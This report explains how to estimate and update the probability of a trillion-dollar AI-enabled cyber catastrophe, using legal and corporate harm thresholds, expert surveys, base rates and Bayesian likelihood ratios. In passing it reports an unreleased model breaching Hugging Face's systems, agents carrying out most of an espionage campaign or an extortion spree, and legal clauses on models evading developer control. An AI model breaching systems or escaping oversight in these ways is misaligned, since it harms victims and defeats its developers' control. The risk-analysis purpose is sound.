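# Indicators for updating estimates of AI-enabled cyber catastrophe risk

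## What is being estimated and which signals bear on it

Researchers, companies and legislators use the term cyber catastrophe for a cyberattack that does exceptional damage to an economy or a population, but they disagree about how much damage qualifies. No cyberattack on record has cost anything near $1 trillion, so nobody can estimate the chance of one that large by counting past cases. Forecasters instead use indirect evidence from tests of AI models, smaller attacks, and the behaviour of defenders and insurers.

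AI has made the question more pressing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, describes risks that are no longer hypothetical, including models finding and exploiting unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorized access to outside databases. A forecaster first has to decide how large an event must be to count as a catastrophe and how much of it must be due to AI, because how far such incidents should move an estimate depends on both choices.

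### How much damage counts

The probability of an AI-enabled cyber catastrophe depends on how large a loss counts as one. Possible thresholds include $1 billion, $100 billion, $1 trillion and a tenth of annual world output. An event that passes a higher threshold also passes every lower one, so the probability can only fall as the threshold rises. As an illustration, if the chance of a loss above *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α), losses above $1 trillion are a thousand times rarer than losses above $1 billion when α = 1, but only about 32 times rarer when α = 0.5. World output exceeds $100 trillion a year, so a tenth of it is more than $10 trillion. Moving from $1 trillion to that threshold cuts the probability by at least another factor of ten when α = 1 and three when α = 0.5. Two people who agree on everything about AI can therefore give estimates a thousandfold apart if they use different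 thresholds.

A threshold measured in deaths does not fit on this scale because deaths do not always rise with financial losses. An attack on hospitals could kill hundreds of people but cause modest financial losses, while a long failure of payment systems could cause very large losses and few deaths.

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025), which applies to developers of the most capable AI models, sets a low threshold for catastrophe. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The casualty threshold fell during drafting, from more than 100 people in one California State Assembly committee analysis to more than 50 in a later Assembly analysis. From January 2027, a state department must recommend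 each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but the required review does not include the harm thresholds. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

OpenAI uses two thresholds for harm. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tracks, defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's compliance document for California and the European Union, sets a far lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. When OpenAI published that document on 28 May 2026, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

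Whether a $100 billion event counts as a catastrophe therefore depends on the definition. It is 100 times California's threshold, so under that definition the outcome being estimated has occurred. It falls at or just below the Preparedness Framework's threshold of "hundreds of billions". For someone estimating a $1 trillion event, it is a warning shot, a smaller disaster that gives evidence about the larger one. The worked examples here define catastrophe as a single $1 trillion event, so they treat a $100 billion event as a signal.

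The restriction to a single event excludes ordinary cybercrime, however large its total cost. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, puts that total at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 20% rise would add $100 billion even if no single attack made headlines, and the data are too patchy for anyone to observe such a rise directly. The figure includes direct losses, the cost of response and spending on defence, but omits stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. A forecast about one large event also needs to state which costs it includes, because that choice alone could determine whether an event near the threshold counts.

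### How much of the attack must be due to AI

Reports of "AI cyberattacks" mix several claims. The weakest is that an attack was AI-linked, meaning that the attackers used AI at some point, whether or not it mattered. A stronger claim is that the attack was AI-enabled, meaning that without AI it would probably have failed, not happened or done much less damage. Who carried out the steps is a separate question. In some attacks, an agent does most of the work. An agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal.

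Suppose that a criminal group breaks into a company whose software manages servers for banks, ports and hospitals in thirty countries. The group sends out a destructive update, and the cost reaches $1.2 trillion. Here are three versions of how it got in:

- The group used a chatbot to polish the English of one fraudulent email and did everything else by hand.
- The group had tried for a year and failed. A model then found a flaw that nobody knew about, and the group's own people did the rest.
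- An agent did nearly everything, from the break-in to the update, but it used a well-known flaw, and the group had managed similar break-ins before without AI.

All three attacks cause the same damage. The first is only AI-linked, so it would not count as an AI-enabled catastrophe. The second is AI-enabled, although people did most of the work. In the third, the agent did most of the work, but the damage probably did not depend on AI, unless the group could not have moved as fast or reached as many victims by hand.

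The official definitions cover different versions. SB 53's clause on cyberattacks covers a model that acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which fits only unsupervised cases of the third version. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm would be "net new", meaning that it could not be caused at that scale, by that kind of actor or for that cost with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI. This test is close to the AI-enabled grade and fits the second version.

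The worked examples count an event only if it is AI-enabled, since the aim is to estimate what AI adds to the danger. This is also the hardest grade to establish, because investigators may find from logs and seized machines that attackers used a model, but they cannot observe whether the same attack would have failed without it and have to make a judgement. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from 2025 that the AI company Anthropic investigated. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used a coding agent to extort 17 organizations in a month. In the other, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations in an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. The espionage case has the higher reported share of AI work, but the extortion case may be the better candidate for AI-enabled, because a state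 can hire skilled people and this criminal apparently had no such skill to fall back on.

### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

Some thresholds concern what a model can do, regardless of the damage that follows, and these use terms from computer security. A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an outsider do something the software's makers never intended, and an exploit is a working method of using that flaw. Vendors fix known vulnerabilities with patches. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor does not yet know about or has not yet patched, so even careful users have no patch to install.

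After first getting into a network, an intruder usually has to gain further permissions and move between machines to reach what it came to steal or destroy. An end-to-end intrusion covers every step from first access to final objective without human help. This is harder against a hardened target, which has current patches, strong access controls and monitoring, although sources differ on how much of this a target needs to count as hardened. Researchers measure the skill safely in a cyber range, a simulated network built for an agent to attack. Some ranges include an active defender, a person or system that notices the attack in progress and responds. Success in a range without one is weaker evidence of how an agent would perform against a company with active defenders.

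OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives two ways for a model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model equipped with tools can qualify if, with no person helping, it finds zero-days of every degree of seriousness and writes working exploits for them. It must be able to do this against many important systems that are in real use and "hardened". A model can also qualify by devising and carrying out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only "a high level desired goal". The level below, "High", already includes end-to-end operations, but against "reasonably hardened" targets and with no requirement for novelty. The boundary between the levels therefore depends partly on whether a target is "hardened" or only "reasonably hardened", and two competent testers could assign the same result to different levels.

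This wording comes from version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeated it almost word for word on 7 August 2026, and in September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied it to a model, GPT-6 Astra, for the first time. The wording may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework. Quoting the 2025 wording in any forecast tied to "Critical" would help readers distinguish a later change of definition from a real-world change.

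A model can be Critical in OpenAI's sense before anyone has been harmed. California's definition instead depends on the amount of harm and does not specify how skilled the model's attack must be. The European Union's text takes a third approach. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary tool that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists cyber offence among the four categories of systemic risk to which the Code gives particular attention. The Code describes this risk as "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", a phrase that specifies no sum of money or number of deaths. The GovAI report points out that this wording could cover many smaller attacks multiplied by AI, as well as a single enormous one.

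OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has to satisfy both jurisdictions, and it includes both kinds of threshold without connecting them. It uses California's $1 billion figure to define risk and the "Critical" wording, nearly unchanged, to define its top tier for cyber offence. The wording of that tier doesn't give the probability that a model which reaches it will cause $1 billion in damage, let alone $1 trillion. Jackson and colleagues find the same weakness in many companies' cyber thresholds, which rest only on capability tests or narrow scenarios and are weakly linked to evidence about harm. Meta is an exception in their survey because it starts from outcomes such as automated attacks on hardened networks or large-scale fraud.

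### From a capable model to a catastrophe

Between a capable model and a trillion-dollar loss lie several steps, and each could fail. The usual route has six links:

1. **Capability.** A model exists that can do the technical work. Tests on cyber ranges and searches for zero-days inform this link.
2. **Access.** Someone dangerous can use the model. The evidence lies in release decisions, the strength of safeguards, thefts of models, and the quality of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run beyond the developer's control.
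3. **An attacker who wants destruction.** Most criminals want to be paid and most spies want to stay unnoticed. Investigations of who uses AI, and for what, bear on this link.
4. **A successful intrusion.** The attack works against a real organization with real defenders. Confirmed incidents are the most direct evidence, and defenders' speed in patching also matters.
5. **Spread through shared systems.** One break-in reaches thousands of organizations because they depend on the same software or supplier. Costly events show how far damage travels, and insurers study such dependence because it can bring all their claims in at once.
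6. **Failed recovery.** Victims cannot restore their systems before the losses mount. Past outages and defenders' recovery exercises inform this link.

The probability of the whole route is the product of the probabilities of its six links, each conditional on the earlier links having held. With invented values for one year of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the product is 0.000135, or about 1 in 7,400. If a new test makes capability certain, the first value rises to 1 and the product rises by only a ninth. If evidence about attackers doubles the third value to 0.2, the product doubles. Once most people accept that models are capable, even a dull report about a destructive group's new tools can therefore change the estimate much more than an impressive test result.

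The multiplication is a simplification, because one development can affect several links. A strong open-weight model both widens access and enlarges the pool of possible attackers, and the same AI can help defenders find flaws and restore systems. Some routes to catastrophe also do not require a person who wants destruction. Axios reported that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and SB 53 has a separate clause for models that evade the control of their developer or user. In such cases, the third link is the chance that an AI agent pursues a harmful course nobody chose. Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which can represent such connections. They are diagrams of linked variables in which new evidence about one changes the probabilities of the others, and the six-link chain is about the simplest example.

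The thresholds also affect which signals the public sees. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and from January 2027 the office must publish anonymized totals in a yearly report. But on a plain reading of the law, an autonomous attack that cost $300 million and injured nobody would not have to be reported unless the model deceived its developer in certain ways. Many useful warning shots would therefore go unreported, so a low count in the state's report would be weak evidence that the risk is low.

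For each signal, the table lists an observation that would raise the estimate and one that would lower it. A signal that could only raise the estimate would be badly specified, because its absence should lower the estimate, even if only slightly.

| Signal | Would raise the estimate | Would lower the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Agents repeatedly complete end-to-end intrusions on hardened ranges with active defenders | Newer, stronger models still stall once a defender responds |
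| Access to models | An open-weight model matches the best restricted models at intrusion | Developers limit such models to vetted users, and safeguards survive outside testing |
| Attackers' aims | Groups with a record of destroying systems begin to run agents | Known AI use stays confined to theft, fraud and espionage |
| Attacks on real organizations | Investigators confirm an AI-enabled intrusion into a hardened target | Investigators trace AI-linked attacks to old flaws and weak passwords |
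| Costly events | An AI-enabled event costs over $100 billion and spreads through shared software | A widespread intrusion ends in quick recovery and small losses |
| Defenders | Attackers exploit new flaws ever further ahead of the patches | Patches reach most systems before attackers exploit the flaws |
| Insurers | Insurers withdraw cover for widespread attacks and give evidence about AI as the reason | Insurers with good claims data extend that cover at steady prices |

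## Choosing the starting estimate

The worked examples in this report concern a single AI-enabled cyber event that costs at least $1 trillion. Nobody seems to have surveyed people about this exact outcome. The nearest published forecasts use different thresholds, deadlines and causes, so a reader has to convert one before using it as a starting estimate.

### Two expert surveys

The most recent relevant survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute keeps a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%.

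The question covered much more than cyber. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems, and then by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. An event also had to meet only one of the two thresholds, more than 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, which makes a large difference. One airliner crash can kill more than 50 people. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that the 2017 NotPetya attack, plausibly the most damaging cyberattack so far, cost about $10 billion. A respondent could therefore consistently give 62% and still think a $100 billion cyberattack unlikely.

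The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel one question specific to cyber, about the yearly losses from cyber-enabled crime that victims report to the FBI. These losses reached nearly $21 billion in 2025, about double the 2022 figure. For 2031, the median expert predicted $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid case. These are totals for ordinary crime, much of it fraud, so we can't infer from them how likely the respondents thought a single enormous attack was. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* contains no cyber forecast from the panel's next wave, which ran from 16 June to 7 July and covered health, growth and life satisfaction.

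*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The survey included cyberattacks in a broader category, "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". It ran in three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which respondents answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For this category, the experts gave a mean probability of 21% (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%) that AI would lead to a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organizations and governments added no further safeguards. With pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards, the estimate was 12%. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm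 on the scale of a civilization.

An engineered pandemic would fall in this category, so 21% is only an upper limit on the panel's estimate for deliberate AI-enabled cyberattacks. It is unclear whether the harm had to come from a single event. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year, which suggests that respondents could count yearly totals. GovAI estimates that ordinary cybercrime already costs more than $100 billion a year, so a respondent who counted totals could have considered the threshold met without imagining any disaster. Respondents also rated only the risks they knew about, and people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

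Past accuracy gives little reason to prefer one kind of forecaster over another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with domain experts on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, and the two groups performed about equally well. Accuracy over three years is weak evidence about forecasts for 2050, but the institute's two medians for 2050, 62% and 70%, are so close that the choice of forecaster hardly matters compared with the choice of question.

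### Forecasting platforms

Online forecasting platforms combine many people's forecasts of the same event. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered disruption to critical infrastructure in the G20 countries before 1 July 2026. It received 327 forecasts from 67 people. The combined forecast was 4% when the question closed, and the question resolved "no".

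Even a two-hour outage or a loss above $1 million could qualify, and credible reports calling the attack "AI-assisted" would have been enough to establish AI's role. Espionage and attacks by criminals without state ties did not count. The 4% was the crowd's last forecast before the deadline, when almost no time remained for an attack, so it can't be used as a six-month forecast or scaled up to a year.

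The "no" is weak evidence by itself. If one person initially gave the event a 4% chance and another gave it 30%, they expected a "no" with probabilities of 96% and 70%. The result therefore favours the first estimate by only about 1.4 to 1.

RAND has since closed the platform and keeps it as an archive, so the question has no successor there. On Metaculus, another forecasting platform, the closest question whose deadline has not passed appears to be *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, which requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In January 2025 its 135 forecasters had a median of 75% and a mean of 64%. A deliberate attack with a working model would probably not count as a malfunction. An older Metaculus question was closer to the subject. It was about whether people would widely attribute an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in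 a G20 country to an AI cyberattack before 2025. It stood at 1% in October 2024, according to the list of similar questions beside dschwarz and will_aldred's *IP theft from AI before 2025*. The question had under three months left by then, so that figure has the same defect as RAND's 4%.

A forecast's deadline can affect its probability more than its damage threshold does. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a market forecast of a 44% chance of an AI disaster costing $1 trillion before 2070. That was higher than the forecast for a disaster of $100 billion or a million deaths, because the forecast for the smaller disaster had a much earlier deadline.

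The most likely source of a more recent estimate is a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models, which the Forecasting Research Institute announced on 11 September in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities. The forecasts run every week, and some cover cyber risk. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that the models' forecasts of the chance that AI kills about a billion people are under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. He adds that the dashboard covers losses from about £1 billion upwards, which people can observe and which may inform estimates of larger ones. Since the models can read published surveys, their agreement with a survey would not be independent confirmation.

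### Why a scenario's cost is not a probability

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to model a cyberattack on a major financial payments system, and put the loss to world output at $3.5 trillion over five years (Lloyd's, 2023). That figure is an average over three versions of the attack, with losses ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. It estimates the loss if the attack happens, so assuming a slower recovery could double it without making the attack any more likely. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reports that Lloyd's acknowledged such attacks "have never been seen".

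Lloyd's published the probabilities separately. It gave the mildest version a 3.32% chance over five years, the middle one 0.50% and the worst 0.12%, for a total of 3.94%. Multiplying the headline figure of $3.5 trillion by this total gives $138 billion, close to the expected loss of $140 billion that Lloyd's reports.

All three versions cost more than $1 trillion, so these probabilities fit the threshold used here better than either survey does. However, they cover attacks with or without AI and only one type of target. Spread over five years, 3.94% is about 0.8% a year. But in the same announcement, Lloyd's labels the three versions as 1-in-30-year, 1-in-200-year and 1-in-1,000-year events, which match yearly probabilities of about 3.3%, 0.5% and 0.1%. If the percentages are yearly, the five-year total is about 18%, more than four times 3.94%.

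| Source | Event | Who gave the estimate | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-driven event of any kind with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 | Experts, superforecasters, public | May–June 2026 | 62%, 70%, 35% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm by 2030 from AI use in cyberattacks or weapons | 34 to 163 experts per risk, from a panel of 272 | September–November 2025 | 21%, or 12% with added safeguards |
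| RAND Forecasting Initiative | State-linked, AI-enabled attack disrupting G20 infrastructure before July 2026 | 67 forecasters | December 2025–July 2026 | 4% at close, resolved "no" |
| Metaculus | AI malfunction with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032 | 135 forecasters | January 2025 | 75% |
| Lloyd’s | Attack on a payments system costing $2.2 trillion or more within five years | Lloyd's and Cambridge modellers | October 2023 | 3.9% as stated |

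### Turning a deadline into a yearly rate

Forecasts with different deadlines become comparable as hazard rates. A hazard rate is the probability per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate *h* is constant, the chance of getting through *T* years without the event is e^(−*hT*). The institute's survey left about 24.5 years to the end of 2050, and a 62% chance of the event leaves a 38% chance of avoiding it:

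e^(−24.5*h*) = 0.38, so *h* = −ln(0.38) / 24.5 ≈ 0.039, or about 3.9% a year.

A constant rate is doubtful when AI capability is rising. The same 62% could come from a rate that starts at 1% a year and climbs steadily to 6.9% by 2050. That path gives a 9% chance of the event by the end of 2031, against about 20% at the constant rate. Someone making a five-year plan with a constant rate would therefore overestimate the risk about twofold if the rate were climbing this way. The experts on the panel do think capability matters, and they put the chance of a global AI-related catastrophe by 2050 about five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow.

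Uncertainty about the rate, by contrast, lowers the estimate as years pass without the event. Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to a dangerous world with a 10% yearly risk and a safer one with 1%. The risk in the first year is 5.5%. After ten years without the event, the safer world looks more likely, and the forecaster's estimate for the next year falls to about 3.5%, even though neither world has changed. Better defences could also lower the actual rate.

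The respondents' own dates allow a rough check of the constant rate. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that the event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031, and a 50% chance that it will happen by 2035. Multiplying these by 62% gives about 16% by the end of 2031 and 31% by the end of 2035. The implied rate is 3.0% a year through 2031, 4.9% from 2032 to 2035 and 3.9% after that. Multiplying medians is only approximate, but the results suggest that the constant rate fits fairly well over ten years and is too high over the first five. For a near deadline, the 2031 answer is therefore a better guide than a calculation back from 2050.

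### The base-rate argument

Sceptics base their starting estimate on the historical record, in which no cyberattack has done damage on the scale of the "cyber Pearl Harbor" that Leon Panetta, then US defense secretary, warned of in 2012. Similar predictions go back further. In some sectors, no attack has come close. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, a GovAI study of the US power grid found that a catastrophic attack would need to cut power to around 100 million people for about a week, roughly 10,000 times the disruption of any grid cyberattack so far. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* that an AI-enabled attack is more likely to be a quiet evolution of familiar tactics than something dramatically new.

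The record does rule out high rates. If the yearly risk of a $1 trillion cyber event had been 10% throughout the thirty or so years of the commercial internet, the chance of seeing none would have been about 4%. At a yearly risk of 1%, that chance would have been 74%, and at 0.1% it would have been 97%, so the record favours 0.1% over 1% by only 1.3 to 1. It also modestly favours the lower reading of the Lloyd's probabilities, since the chance of no such event in thirty years would have been 79% at 0.8% a year and 30% at 3.9%.

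Defenders of the forecasts reply that a new capability can end a quiet period, as happened in 2017. Halstead and Righetti describe how individual hackers regularly released large computer worms between 1998 and 2005, until better security made this much harder. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked powerful exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and within two months attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya. An analyst who had projected the years after 2005 forward would have badly underestimated 2017, because the leak suddenly made scarce exploits available to everyone. A model that could write such exploits on request would also make them much easier to get.

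The precedent also supports the sceptics, because even with those exploits NotPetya cost about 1% of the $1 trillion threshold. Halstead and Righetti think that worst-case versions of the two attacks could have cost around $100 billion, which is still a tenth of the threshold. New exploits made large attacks more frequent, but they did not remove the limits on how far damage spreads or how long recovery takes. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* reports that analysts at Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker, argued that AI alone does not create the shared points of failure that worry catastrophe modellers, although it will probably make cyber events more frequent and more severe. The old record is therefore a poor guide to how often capable attackers will break in, but a better guide to what happens afterwards, unless AI also changes how systems depend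 on one another.

Another objection is that the probabilities are guesses presented as measurements. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay reposted in autumn 2026, argues that estimates of the risk of human extinction do not come from any validated model or method. The essay limits this claim to extinction, and one of its two authors advises the institute's expert panel. Cyber losses are easier to estimate because smaller ones happen every year. But a $1 trillion loss is far beyond the data, so a starting estimate for that threshold should have a range of at least a factor of ten.

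### A figure to start from

There are two ways to make a rough estimate. The first starts with the 3.9% a year from the institute's survey. If a third of those events would be cyberattacks, and a tenth of those attacks would qualify through $100 billion in damage rather than through 50 deaths, the rate falls to 0.13% a year. Both fractions are guesses. Raising the threshold from $100 billion to $1 trillion then divides the rate by ten if α = 1, or by about three if α = 0.5, the same two values used in the earlier comparison of thresholds. The result is between 0.013% and 0.04% a year.

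The second route starts from Lloyd's figure of 0.8% a year. If AI were decisive in half of such attacks, which is again a guess, the rate would be 0.4%. The lowest and highest results differ by a factor of about thirty, so the geometric mean makes more sense than an ordinary average, which the higher number would dominate. The geometric mean is about 0.07%. Rounded up, it gives a starting estimate of **0.1% a year**, or about 0.5% over five years, with a plausible range from 0.01% to 0.5% a year. Readers who disagree with a guessed fraction can change it and follow the same steps.

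### Estimates that predate the tests of autumn 2026

The published estimates were made at different times, with different knowledge of what AI could do. Saeri and colleagues finished their survey in November 2025, before Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, a model much better at writing exploits than its predecessors. Halstead and Righetti also surveyed forecasters before Mythos, asking when AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop the kind of exploit behind WannaCry. The median answer was 2031 among experts and 2029 among superforecasters, and their report now calls both dates conservative. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry’s Glass Jaw* similarly suggests that actuaries revisit their assumptions about how often attacks occur.

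The institute's respondents answered in May and June 2026, and some cited Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos. Their 62% figure therefore already reflects that model, so raising it because of Mythos would count the same news twice. The figure does not reflect the July breach of Hugging Face or the autumn tests of agents on simulated networks.

An estimate made before those tests can still serve as a starting point, but it should then be adjusted for how surprising the results would have been to the forecasters when they answered. By Bayes' rule, a result cannot multiply the probability of catastrophe by more than one divided by the probability forecasters had given that result. If the June panel had thought an autumn success 80% likely, the success could raise their estimate by at most a quarter. If they had thought it 10% likely, the limit would be tenfold. The passage of time alone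 matters much less. Assuming a constant rate, six months without an event lowers the 62% to about 61%.

If the institute repeats its question after the tests, the new answer should replace the old one. A forecaster who adopts the new figure and then raises it because of the autumn results would count those results twice.

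## Deciding beforehand how far a signal should move the estimate

It is best for forecasters to decide how far a piece of evidence should change their estimate before they see it. Once an alarming test result is in the news, one reader will feel that it was bound to happen and another that nobody could have foreseen it, and the two will update by very different amounts. If both had written down a few probabilities in advance, they could calculate how far to update.

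### Odds and likelihood ratios

Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance of an AI-enabled cyber catastrophe by the end of 2035. The signal is that AI agents pass a certain demanding test next year, which the forecaster thinks has a 60% chance of happening if the catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if it is not. These numbers are illustrative. The starting estimate of 0.1% a year comes to about 0.9% by the end of 2035, and 4% is near the top of the plausible range around it.

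A forecaster can picture 1,000 possible futures that fit what they know today. The catastrophe happens in 40 of them, and agents pass the test in 24 of those 40. Agents also pass in 192 of the 960 futures without a catastrophe. If agents pass, 216 futures remain, 24 of them with the catastrophe, so the estimate rises from 4% to 24/216, or 11%. If they fail, 784 futures remain, 16 of them with the catastrophe, so the estimate falls to 2%.

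Odds give the same answer faster. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, becomes a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of the signal if the catastrophe is coming, divided by its chance if the catastrophe is not coming. A probability of 4% is odds of 1 to 24. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 60/20 = 3, so the odds become 3 to 24, or 1 to 8, which is a probability of about 11%. A failure has a ratio of 40/80 = 0.5, so the odds become 1 to 48, or about 2%. When the catastrophe is unlikely, the new probability is approximately the old one multiplied by the ratio, so someone who started at 0.9% would move to about 2.7% after a pass.

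The size of the update does not depend on how dramatic the signal is. A spectacular attack that is equally likely in the safe and dangerous futures has a ratio of 1 and should not change the estimate. Rare signals can still be informative. A signal with a 6% chance of appearing if the catastrophe is coming and a 2% chance if it is not also has a ratio of 3, so seeing it would also raise the estimate to 11%. Not seeing it would lower the estimate only to 3.8%, because it was unlikely to appear in either case.

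Few real tests end in a plain pass or fail, so the forecaster should also give probabilities for the results in between. Suppose the chances that agents finish the test, get halfway or get nowhere are 60%, 25% and 15% if the catastrophe is coming, and 20%, 30% and 50% if it is not. These results would move the 4% estimate to 11%, 3.4% or 1.2%, respectively. Getting halfway would therefore lower the estimate slightly, although a news story about it could easily sound alarming.

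### The largest update a signal can justify

Write *p* for today's estimate, *q* for the chance that the signal will appear, *p*₁ for the estimate if it appears and *p*₀ for the estimate if it does not. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models find informative questions on the way to a long-range forecast, uses this identity:

*p* = *q* *p*₁ + (1 − *q*) *p*₀

Today's estimate is the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. In the running example *q* is 21.6%, since the signal appears in 216 of the 1,000 futures, and the weighted average of 11.1% and 2.0% is indeed 4%. Because *p*₀ cannot be negative, *q* *p*₁ cannot exceed *p*, and therefore:

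*p*₁ ≤ *p* / *q*

This is the limit used earlier for the June survey, which is the old estimate divided by the probability the forecaster had given the signal. A signal expected at 80% can raise an estimate of 4% to 5% at most, however frightening it looks. The estimate reaches 5% only if the catastrophe cannot happen without the signal, in which case the signal's absence would have cut the estimate to zero. In the running example, the limit is 18.5%, but the estimate reaches only 11% because the signal appears in 60% of the futures with a catastrophe.

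By the same limit, a forecaster who triples an estimate after a test result implies that they gave that result at most a one-in-three chance beforehand. It is inconsistent to say both that the result was bound to happen and that it greatly changes the estimate.

The absence of a signal can also provide only limited reassurance. If a signal had only a 1% chance of appearing, its absence cannot bring a 4% estimate below about 3%. The identity also means that forecasters contradict themselves if they expect new evidence to raise their estimate on average. If they think next year's tests will do so, they should raise the estimate today.

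All of this depends on knowing *q*, which is hard to remember accurately after the event, so the forecaster has to record beforehand how likely each signal was. A usable record contains the exact wording of the signal, its deadline, the source that will settle whether it appeared, and its probability with and without the catastrophe. These probabilities and the starting estimate determine *q*, which the forecaster can check against a direct guess. In the running example, the numbers imply that a pass is 21.6% likely. If the forecaster feels that it is about 50% likely, the numbers are inconsistent. If the 50% is right and the chance of a pass given a catastrophe is still 60%, then the chance of a pass without one must be nearly 50% as well, and a pass would raise the estimate only to 4.8%.

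Related news may also arrive before the deadline. If a weaker model nearly passes the test in March, a pass in June would be less surprising than it seemed in January. The forecaster should then revise *q* along with the main estimate, because part of the update has already happened.

### A survey about AI-enabled worms

The GovAI study by Halstead and Righetti is one of the few published attempts to quantify how far a cyber capability should move a risk estimate. It covers worms (malicious software that spreads from one computer to another by itself) that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. Halstead and Righetti argue that the hardest part of making such a worm is what they call an elite exploit, which needs no action by the victim, lets an attacker run code remotely with at least administrator privileges, and works against more than 10 million systems.

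Their risk model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class it multiplies two probabilities for the coming year. Capability is the chance that an attacker in the class could launch such a worm, and willingness is the chance that at least one attacker in the class would launch it if able. If *p*ᵢ is this product for class *i*, the chance of at least one attack is:

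1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)

With invented values of 5%, 3% and 2% for three classes and zero for the others, the combined chance is 9.7%. This is slightly below the sum of 10%, which counts years with two attackers twice. Multiplying the 9.7% by the damage gives the expected loss from the first major worm. The model stops at the first worm because it might lead to better defences or to copycats, and Halstead and Righetti thought both effects too hard to model.

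They ran the model twice to find what AI would add. The first run assumed no further improvements in AI, and the second assumed a result they call Elite Exploit Uplift. In that result, a study at the end of 2025 finds that frontier AI lets 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. By default, they also assumed that the AI models were open-weight and had no safeguards. The condition therefore covers both capability and access, so a company that reached the same capability but restricted access to its model would meet only the capability part. The second run leaves out any benefit defenders would get from the same AI.

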